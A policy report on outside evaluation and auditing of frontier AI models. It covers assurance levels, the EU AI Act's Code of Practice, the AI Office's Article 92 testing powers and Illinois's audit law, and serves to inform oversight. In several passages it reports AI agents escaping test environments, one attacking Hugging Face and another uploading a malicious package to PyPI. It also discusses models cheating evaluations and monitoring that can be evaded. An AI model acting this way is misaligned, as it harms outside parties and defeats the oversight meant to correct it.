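| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some access to model internals, internal records and staff in several departments | That the areas they sample are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
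| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, for example through compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied encryption methods | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that the designers of the checks did not know about |

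For the biological claim, an AAL-1 auditor could report finding no sign of serious help in a few weeks of tests. METR had roughly this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the developer's own tests, check that the company followed its release procedure, and confirm that the model on sale was the one tested. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any part of the company, including contractor platforms. Even then, Anthropic's gap might have been hard to spot, because the faulty setting also stopped the logging that monitoring normally relies on, and an auditor would have had to notice that the records were missing.

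The levels describe confidence in a finding, not how strict the standard is. An AAL-4 auditor could be almost certain that a company had met a lenient threshold. More access could help auditors detect when a model cheats, but they would still have to decide how to score that model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year, given enough investment. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed technical research. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

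The audits would also have to cover more than one model at a time. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic company-wide assessments as much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release, at least for misalignment (the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend). Companies often use their newest models internally before release, so a check at release may come too late for this risk.

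## When does the AI Act require an external evaluation of a model?

The AI Act never explicitly requires an external evaluation. For most leading providers, the requirement comes from the Code of Practice, under which outside evaluators must test a new model before it goes on the EU market, unless one of two exceptions applies. Providers that have not signed the Code have to persuade the Commission that what they do instead is adequate.

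### The wording of the Act

Article 55(1), as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, places two relevant duties on providers of models with systemic risk, but neither specifies who must do the testing. Point (a) requires providers to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Point (b) requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether the risks come from the model's development, release or use. Point (b) is broader, since a provider could test a model well and still fail to act on the results.

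Recital 114 mentions external testing, but the words "as appropriate" leave open whether testing should be internal or external. On the natural reading, the provider may choose either. On a stricter reading, internal testing is sometimes not appropriate, for example when a company has no staff who understand biological weapons.

A recital cannot create a duty, so the stricter reading needs support from Article 55 itself. The article's phrase "state of the art" describes protocols and tools, not the people who use them, which weakens the argument that it now includes outside testing. The courts have had little opportunity to settle the question because enforcement has only just begun.

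### The default under the Code

The Code is more specific. Its chapter on safety and security (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the signatories' own evaluations. This duty is part of the full risk assessment a signatory must carry out before placing a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

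The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must examine at least four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

An outside test of a model's hacking skills therefore does not cover biological weapons.

During development, the Code requires only lighter tests, which the company can run itself, so it can use a new model internally for months before any outsider evaluates it. A model can already cause harm at this stage. In July 2026, an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

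The provider decides whether the model's risks are acceptable and does not need the evaluators' approval. It explains in its Model Report, a file it must give the AI Office, whether and how the evaluators influenced that decision. The provider also assesses, at least once a year, whether it is following its own safety framework. The evaluators don't have to check this, so the Code requires an external evaluation but not an audit.

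### When a signatory can do without outside evaluators

The first exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider compares the new model with a reference model, separately for each risk. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
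- The provider knows of no other reason, such as weaker safeguards, to think that the risk is materially higher.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment, with a Model Report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. But the Code does not require outsiders to have tested the reference model, so a model could avoid external evaluation because it resembles an older one that no outsider evaluated.

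Small changes could also add up, because the Code does not expressly prevent a provider from using each update as the reference for the next. Suppose a provider releases five updates, each scoring two points higher than the last on a cyber benchmark. Each gain may be minor, but the fifth update scores ten points above the original. The AI Office could still object, because signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

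The second exception applies when a signatory cannot appoint qualified evaluators "despite using early search efforts". The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then account for the uncertainty caused by the missing evaluation when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A provider could abuse this exception by offering a fee too low or confidentiality terms too strict for qualified evaluators to accept, because the Code does not specify what happens in that case. There may also be a real shortage of evaluators. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the chapter, but warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

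A provider that uses no outside evaluators must justify this in its Model Report. The AI Office can therefore challenge a weak justification, but the public may never see it. The published summary only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and a provider does not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

### Access, time and small firms

Outside evaluators must get the same kinds of resources as the company's own evaluation teams:

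- **Access.** This includes, "as appropriate", the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** Evaluators may need to see relevant training data, the standing instructions the model receives and earlier test results.
- **Time.** The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. This is an example and not a fixed minimum.
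- **Computing power and technical support.** Evaluators need enough of both to repeat tests and to fix software errors that make a model look less capable than it is.

With these resources, evaluators should be able to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. For example, a few simple prompts are not enough to test for misuse by a professional hacking group. The provider may not store or analyse the test questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

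Evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. The Code does not specify when a fee amounts to financial dependence. In June 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on what independence and qualifications it should expect of evaluators (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

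The Code also provides for outside testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators more freedom to publish than they have before release, when a confidentiality agreement can restrict them. Signatories only have to offer access, and no evaluator is obliged to use it.

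Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the next size up, are not exempt from external evaluation. They can ask the AI Office for help, which it "may" provide, and can submit less detailed Model Reports. Requiring evaluation regardless of size makes sense if the danger depends on the model rather than the company's size, but a small company without help could find it expensive.

### A new model and a minor update

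Suppose a signatory trains a model that clearly outperforms its predecessor in general and is much better at finding flaws in software. The Code would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider looks for evaluators while it is still training the model, and opens a public call if it does not know any suitable ones.
2. It compares the new model with its predecessor. Because the general benchmark scores are clearly higher, the first exception fails for every risk, even for manipulation, where the specific scores may not have changed.
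3. Outside evaluators test the model for each risk, typically for at least 20 business days. Several teams can work at the same time.
4. The provider combines their results with its own and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, or keep it off the market.
5. By the day of release, it sends the AI Office the Model Report with any available reports from the evaluators. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and has an interim version.

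A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing would take eight weeks. The provider can roughly halve the delay by searching for evaluators during training. If it finds none, the second exception lets it continue, but it must account for the added uncertainty.

A provider releasing its first model has no earlier model of its own to use in the comparison. It can use a competitor's model only if it knows enough about that model, which in practice may limit the choice to models whose parameters anyone can download.

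For updates, the answer depends on the effect of the change and not on how much work it took:

| Change to a model that outsiders have already evaluated | Likely result under the Code |
|---|---|
| Friendlier tone; scores and safeguards unchanged | No new external evaluation |
| Slightly better at a cyber benchmark | No new external evaluation if the provider can show that the risk has not materially increased |
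| Same model with new tools or much more computing time per answer | If this materially changes what the model can do, a new full assessment before the change goes live, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies |

The last row is easy to overlook because the provider has not retrained the model, but a chatbot that could only describe a cyberattack might be able to carry one out once it can run software.

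Signatories must also update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months, based on a full risk assessment. They can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it is similarly safe, or if they will release a more capable model in less than a month. They do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a recent external evaluation may still count.

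### The drafting dispute

The Code's first draft called for independent expert testing before deployment, an idea that remained controversial until the end of the drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in March 2025, contained 16 commitments specific to models with systemic risk. The final version of the chapter on these models has ten and sets out the rules on external evaluation in an appendix.

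During the last round of drafting, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for a firm mandate. Their position statement, which the European think tank interface published, gives four main reasons:

- **Conflicts of interest.** Companies profit from releasing their models, and testers have a lot of discretion over methods. A company that tests its own model is therefore marking its own exam.
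- **Consistency.** EU law requires outside checks of products such as syringes and boilers, and of large platforms under the DSA.
- **Smaller customers.** A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a large company's model usually has to accept the terms it is offered.
- **A market for evaluators.** New evaluation organisations are more likely to form if they can count on demand, which would also lower costs for small providers.

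Outside auditors approved Enron's and Wirecard's accounts for years, so the two scandals are weak evidence for Soder and Oueslati's case against relying on internal checks. The platform audits raise similar doubts about how much a mandate achieves by itself. The argument about smaller customers is more convincing, because these companies rarely have the access or expertise to test a model properly themselves.

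Soder and Oueslati report "mounting opposition from industry representatives". They respond to the worry that a mandate would stifle innovation by saying that the cost is minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. Cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues make this plausible.

Delay is a more serious objection, since 20 business days is a long time when competitors release new models every few months. Providers can also object that outside access creates security risks, which the Code lets them take into account when they decide how much access is adequate. Their best legal argument is that the Act lets them choose between internal and external testing, and that a code meant to help them comply should not remove that choice. But the Code is voluntary, so a provider that wants to keep the choice can decline to sign.

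The final Code is close to what Soder and Oueslati wanted:

| | Soder and Oueslati's proposal | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | External assessment by default | External evaluation by default |
| No qualified evaluator | Exemption after a four-week search | Exemption after early search efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days |
| Similarly safe model | No exemption | Exemption |
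| What outsiders examine | The model and the provider's risk management | The model |
| Approval of evaluators | Accreditation scheme run by the AI Office | General qualification criteria that the provider applies |

The exemption for similar models makes sense in principle, because evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on new dangers. The narrower scope is a bigger loss, because tests of the model can easily miss failures like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

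### Providers that have not signed

A provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta did not sign the code, so it must do this as long as no such standard exists.

Meta could rely on its own testers and argue that their work is as good as an outside evaluation. It would not need to conduct a public search for evaluators or prove that its model resembles an earlier one. But it could not rely on the Code's exceptions, and the Commission could use the Code as evidence of what adequate testing looks like. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already uses the Code as a benchmark, comparing its rules with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies.

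The Commission plans to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that other providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Refusing to sign may therefore lead to more outside testing, since the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92.

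### Practice in 2026 and the AI Office's first questions

Outside bodies have tested some of the most capable models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic initially made Mythos Preview available only to selected partners. By May, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body to have tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

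One such evaluation may not be enough to satisfy the Code. METR's tests covered software tasks and the automation of AI research, which are mainly relevant to loss of control. OpenAI would still need outside evaluators for biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, or a valid exception for each.

In August 2026, the AI Office first used its new powers to ask providers about this. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a Commission spokesman had confirmed on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn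 post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend.

The Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and questions on copyright and training data to about 20, according to Virkkunen's account in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. On safety, the Commission asked how companies had used external experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. It also sent guidance on conducting an external evaluation. Virkkunen stressed that evaluators need expertise and enough time because advanced models are becoming harder to assess.

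The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the AI Office normally prefers informal discussions and uses its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. An information request is still an early step and does not mean that the provider has broken the law, but providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

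Virkkunen described the duty more strictly than the Act does. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she called the use of external experts to test very capable models "an obligation of the AI Act". For signatories, this fairly summarises the default but omits the exceptions. For Meta, it would be a new and contestable reading of Article 55, unless the Commission can show that in-house testing alone is inadequate.

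By early November, the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. It had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about how many incidents their models had caused and which had happened in Europe.

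## Could the regulator evaluate models itself instead?

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a general-purpose model itself, whether or not the provider has signed the Code of Practice. Public testers have no client to please, so routine use of this power could remove much of the need for audits that developers commission. But the Act provides for these evaluations as a tool for investigations and sets no schedule for them, and no Article 92 evaluation was publicly known as of 1 December 2026.

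### How an Article 92 evaluation works

The European Commission's *Article 92* reproduces the provision as it stood in July 2026. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Together they set out roughly five steps:

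1. **Grounds (paragraph 1).** The AI Office needs one of two grounds: insufficient answers to a formal information request, or an investigation of systemic risk. The second ground covers only models with systemic risk, but it requires neither an earlier information request nor a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel.
2. **Consultation (paragraphs 1 and 7).** The AI Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, but does not need its approval. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access.
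3. **Testers (paragraph 2).** The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel.
4. **Access (paragraphs 3 to 5).** The Commission can request access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. It must state its legal basis, its reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.
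5. **Consequences.** Other articles of the Act let the Commission order corrective measures or fine the provider.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set a minimum rate at which the provider must let requests through, so that the provider cannot stall the tests.

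The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' work where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. The provider could otherwise learn the test questions from the logs and train later models on them. But logs also help detect when an agent has left its test environment, so without the provider's logs the Commission would need good records of its own.

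### Choosing the experts

The Commission can find experts through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

Under the DSA, an auditor cannot audit a platform if it sold that platform related services in the previous 12 months. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate an AI model, it only has to take the expert's contracts into account, but this includes contracts with all model providers, not just the one whose model is being evaluated. An organisation that tested a model for Anthropic in spring could therefore face questions before evaluating an OpenAI model in autumn. The Commission could still appoint it, which may be necessary because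 evaluators often gain their experience by working with developers.

The provider can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

### Orders and fines

If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. It can also accept commitments from the provider and make them binding.

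In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this on a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

The Act caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies if the provider intentionally or negligently fails to give access to the model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Without this fine, a provider that expected a damaging result would have a good reason to refuse access.

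Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as the European Commission's *Article 101* sets out.

### Models that are still in testing

It is unclear how far these powers apply before a model is on the market. Some lawyers argue the Act does not cover models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing. The official added that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same uncertainty.

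Even on the official's reading, the AI Office would usually have to wait for a release or an incident before it could demand access. Its power is therefore weakest before release, when a test could prevent the most harm. A voluntary agreement can cover unreleased models, because a developer can show them to anyone it likes.

### Staff, experts and test facilities

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for new enforcement tasks, which would bring the total to 183. The new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that called for early use of the new powers, thinks the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

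The AI Office may have too few staff to evaluate every model itself. If it tested one new model a year from each of the ten or so companies to which it sent safety questions in August, for each of the four risks in the Code, it would run about 40 evaluations a year. If each took three people 20 working days, the total would be 2,400 person-days, or about 11 full-time staff. If each company released three such models a year, the AI Office would need about 33 people, nearly its whole safety team. The team size of three is an assumption, and the same staff also have to read the providers' Model Reports and follow up incidents.

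The scientific panel adds expertise but not a standing team of testers. Its 60 experts, appointed by the Commission in June 2026, serve in a personal capacity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests. In late November it was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

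Two other EU bodies already test models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, is comparing the capabilities and risks of leading models from the United States, Europe and China. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tests American and Chinese models. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked the two to build a joint testing platform. The Commission has also said it is working on secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself.

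### Access by agreement

ENISA has gained access to models without a formal order, but some access took much longer than others. On 10 September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had begun testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA got access to Astra about a week after its launch. It got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic's first announcement in April, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic agreed in principle in June but did not provide access until September.

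In between, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked for ENISA to get access, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to act, but the Commission did not say whether political pressure played a part. ENISA does not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and its tests do not count as an Article 92 evaluation.

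The public record contains no sign of a formal evaluation either. The Commission's account of the scientific panel's November meeting mentions information requests but no model tests. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not list a planned evaluation among the topics of the Board's 18 November meeting. An evaluation may still have begun, since the AI Office could have consulted the Board in confidence. But the lack of any public sign fits the sequence that Commission vice-president Virkkunen described in ECO, where information requests always come first and investigations may follow.

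### The British and American institutes

A state evaluator can test models without legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, does so by agreement with developers. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The Decoder reported in May that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the model but still had no access to it. The Commission's spokesperson avoided the question of whether it had formally requested access.

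This suggests that a developer may give access to a public body that cannot force it to, though it is not a fair comparison of voluntary access with legal powers, because the Commission could not yet enforce its own. An institute with experienced testers can offer the developer something useful, such as an early warning about a dangerous capability. But the developer decides which version the institute sees and when, and it can stop cooperating without paying a fine.

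The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Department of Commerce. It too has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration changed its name and priorities. Britain also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name that year. A government can therefore redirect its evaluators when its policy changes, even if developers have no influence over them.

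State testing can also cause harm. In a series of tests by the UK institute in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Private testing has had the same problem. Four Anthropic models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. But a regulator whose own test damaged a company would also have to investigate itself. The Commission should therefore show that its test environments are secure before it runs powerful agents in them.

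### Independence, powers and secrets

The best argument for evaluation by the regulator is that the provider does not choose, hire or pay the tester. METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text it published about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 92 of the AI Act does not give providers a right to approve the Commission's conclusions.

A regulator can still depend on a company in other ways. In 2026 the Commission wanted early access to models and prompt reports of incidents, but it could not reliably compel early access. It might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed a company if it feared the company would then cooperate less. Legal powers reduce this problem only if companies expect the Commission to use them.

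Those powers also let a regulator check what companies tell it. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An information request cannot uncover behaviour that the company does not know about, but testing the model might.

But Article 92 covers models, and many failures are in how the company operates. The AI Office could have tested a Claude model for weeks without learning that the biological safeguards were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The AI Office has broader powers over some AI systems. According to Mondaq, it can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates a system whose provider also built the underlying model. Those systems could include a developer's own chatbot, so it might find some company-wide problems that way.

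Governments also hold classified information that private testers lack, and an evaluator may need it to judge whether a model helps with a biological or nuclear weapon. A national institute can work with its country's security services. This argument is weaker for the AI Office, which would have to rely on the member states' help because national security remains their responsibility.

### Skills, politics and cooperation

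Opponents of public evaluation can point out that governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries. A small team could lose much of its expertise if three or four people left. The Commission can partly solve this by appointing outside experts for particular tests, but it would still need enough skilled staff of its own to recognise a poor evaluation.

Political pressure is harder to fix. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares reported that Donald Trump responded by threatening retaliation and complaining that Brussels was "robbing" US firms. An adverse finding about a leading American model could provoke a similar reaction. Pressure does not always work, since the Commission did fine Google, and also fined X under the DSA. The scientific panel also gives the Commission some protection, because a public alert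 from independent experts would be awkward to ignore. Private auditors face less pressure from foreign governments but more from their clients.

A third problem is that Article 92 evaluations are occasional, while developers change their models and safeguards within weeks. Embedded evaluation, in which outsiders have employee-like access for an extended period, could help, and the European Commission has invited experts to a workshop on it. But placing two people at each of ten companies would take 20 staff, more than half of the current safety team. Embedded evaluation may also fit poorly with Article 92, which requires a stated purpose and reasons for each access request.

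Finally, testers depend on the provider's cooperation even when they have a legal right to access. A provider could supply a slightly different version of the model or leave out a tool that makes it more capable. The implementing regulation prohibits constraints that materially impede an evaluation, but the evaluators would have to notice them first. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, largely avoid this problem. The Joint Research Centre runs Chinese open-weight models on its own secure infrastructure without having negotiated special access with their developers. It cannot do the same with the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were at the centre of the 2026 incidents.

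Cooperation carries a risk for providers too. If the Commission held a copy of a leading model's weights, thieves could steal them from the Commission as well as from the provider. In May 2026, the Commission's spokesperson gave no details of how it would protect its access to powerful models. The implementing regulation now requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, and the Commission could also avoid making a copy by running tests on the provider's premises or servers.

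### Tester, buyer or checker of auditors

A regulator can test models itself, pay others to test them, or check the work of private auditors that developers hire.

| | Tester | Buyer of tests | Checker of private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | The regulator's staff | Experts whom the regulator selects | Auditors whom the developer hires |
| Basis in the AI Act | Article 92(1) | Article 92(2) | No audit duty; the AI Office can read outside evaluators' reports under the Code and use Article 92 where its conditions are met |
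| Who pays | Mainly the public | Mainly the public | The developer, plus a smaller public budget for checks |
| What the regulator needs | Many skilled testers and secure facilities | Staff who can specify and judge tests | Clear standards, access to auditors' files and a small test team |
| Main weakness | It can cover few models | The best evaluators may have ties to developers | Auditors may try to please their clients |

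Suppose a company releases a model that is much better than earlier models at finding flaws in software. A regulator that tests the model itself would need its own cybersecurity specialists and a secure network for them to attack. A regulator that buys the evaluation would write the contract, choose the evaluator and receive the report directly. A regulator that checks the developer's audit would read the auditor's report, inspect the test records and repeat some of the attacks.

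The regulator could probably afford to buy tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so ten would cost $3 million to $6 million. The supply of independent evaluators will probably limit testing more than money will.

A small public team would achieve the most by checking the work of private auditors. Suppose an auditor does poor work on all ten of its audits in a year, and the regulator randomly selects each audit with a probability of 10% for a back-check, in which it repeats part of the audit. The chance that it selects at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Over two years and 20 audits, the chance is about 88%. The regulator would do only a fraction of the testing, but the auditor would face a serious risk of getting caught.

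Back-checks would be less conclusive for capability evaluations than for figures in a transparency report. If the regulator gets a model to complete an attack that the auditor could not get it to complete, the auditor may have been careless, or the regulator may have found a better prompt. To tell the difference, the regulator would need to see the auditor's prompts, tools and number of attempts. It would also need enough testing experience to judge them, so it would have to keep running some evaluations itself even if its main role were to check auditors' work.

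The AI Office's limited staffing is therefore a reason to combine private audits for routine checks, commissioned tests for specialised risks, and the Office's own evaluations where it doubts the results or an incident has occurred. The AI Act already lets the Office commission tests and run its own evaluations. Private audits of every frontier developer would need a new legal duty, because the Code's outside evaluators test models but do not audit companies, and Meta has not signed the Code.

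## Which laws already require outside audits of AI?

Few laws require outside audits of AI. In the United States, New York City has required them for automated hiring tools since 2023, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028. California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. New York State considered requiring audits of frontier developers but left the requirement out of its final law. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for an outside auditor.

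### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first U.S. law to require outside audits of AI, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

The duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. A small laboratory with a very capable model would therefore be exempt, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires external evaluation regardless of company size.

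The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's Code, is not a separate category.

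Each year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, by default every three months;
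- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks and its framework.

The framework must address ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, internal use and the security of model weights. But the developer decides where to set the thresholds and what to do when a model reaches them. If a framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model for biological risks, and the company releases one without such a test, the auditor could report a material deviation. If the framework only promised to "consider" outside testing, the same release might comply. The Act requires a review of whether the developer follows its framework, but does not expressly require a review of whether the framework is adequate.

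The audit also leaves out some of the Act's other duties. Section 15 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the auditor only has to check compliance with Section 10. Yet the Act is stricter about federal alternatives, letting a developer comply with a federal rule instead only if that rule requires audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment.

The first audits could be limited because the duty to have a framework and the audit duty both start on 1 January 2028. The Act does not specify what period an audit must cover, and an auditor who started work that January would have almost no record of compliance to examine.

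### How Illinois differs from the DSA

Illinois has copied the basic arrangement of the DSA, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Many of the details differ:

| | DSA | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the auditor's ties | No related services for 12 months before and after the audit; at most 10 consecutive years | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; no waiting period or rotation |
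| Fee | May not depend on the result | May not depend on the result |
| Yardstick | The DSA's duties, with the platform's benchmarks as a starting point | The duties in Section 10, including the developer's own framework |
| How to audit | Reasonable assurance and the Commission's detailed procedures | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Result | A graded conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion | Whether the developer "substantially complied", with any material deviations |
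| Company's response | Follow the recommendations or explain why not, within a month | No formal response required |
| What the regulator receives | The full report | A report with redactions |
| What the public receives | A redacted report within three months | A redacted report and a summary within 30 days |

The Illinois Act requires a developer that removes passages from its report to tell the public what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as secrecy permits. Readers of DSA audits get no such explanation. The state has weaker access to the report than the Commission does, because the Act gives the attorney general and the emergency management agency access "with redactions". Legislators may have expected these authorities to obtain full copies in some cases, since the Act exempts unredacted reports in their possession from freedom of information requests.

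Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. The Act does not mention access to models, computer systems or staff, which auditors of platforms have under the DSA, so an auditor and a developer could disagree about what counts as material. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These precautions make sense for model weights and instructions for dangerous experiments, but they could leave few records for checking the auditor's work later. The Act also does not provide for back-checks or other inspections of auditors.

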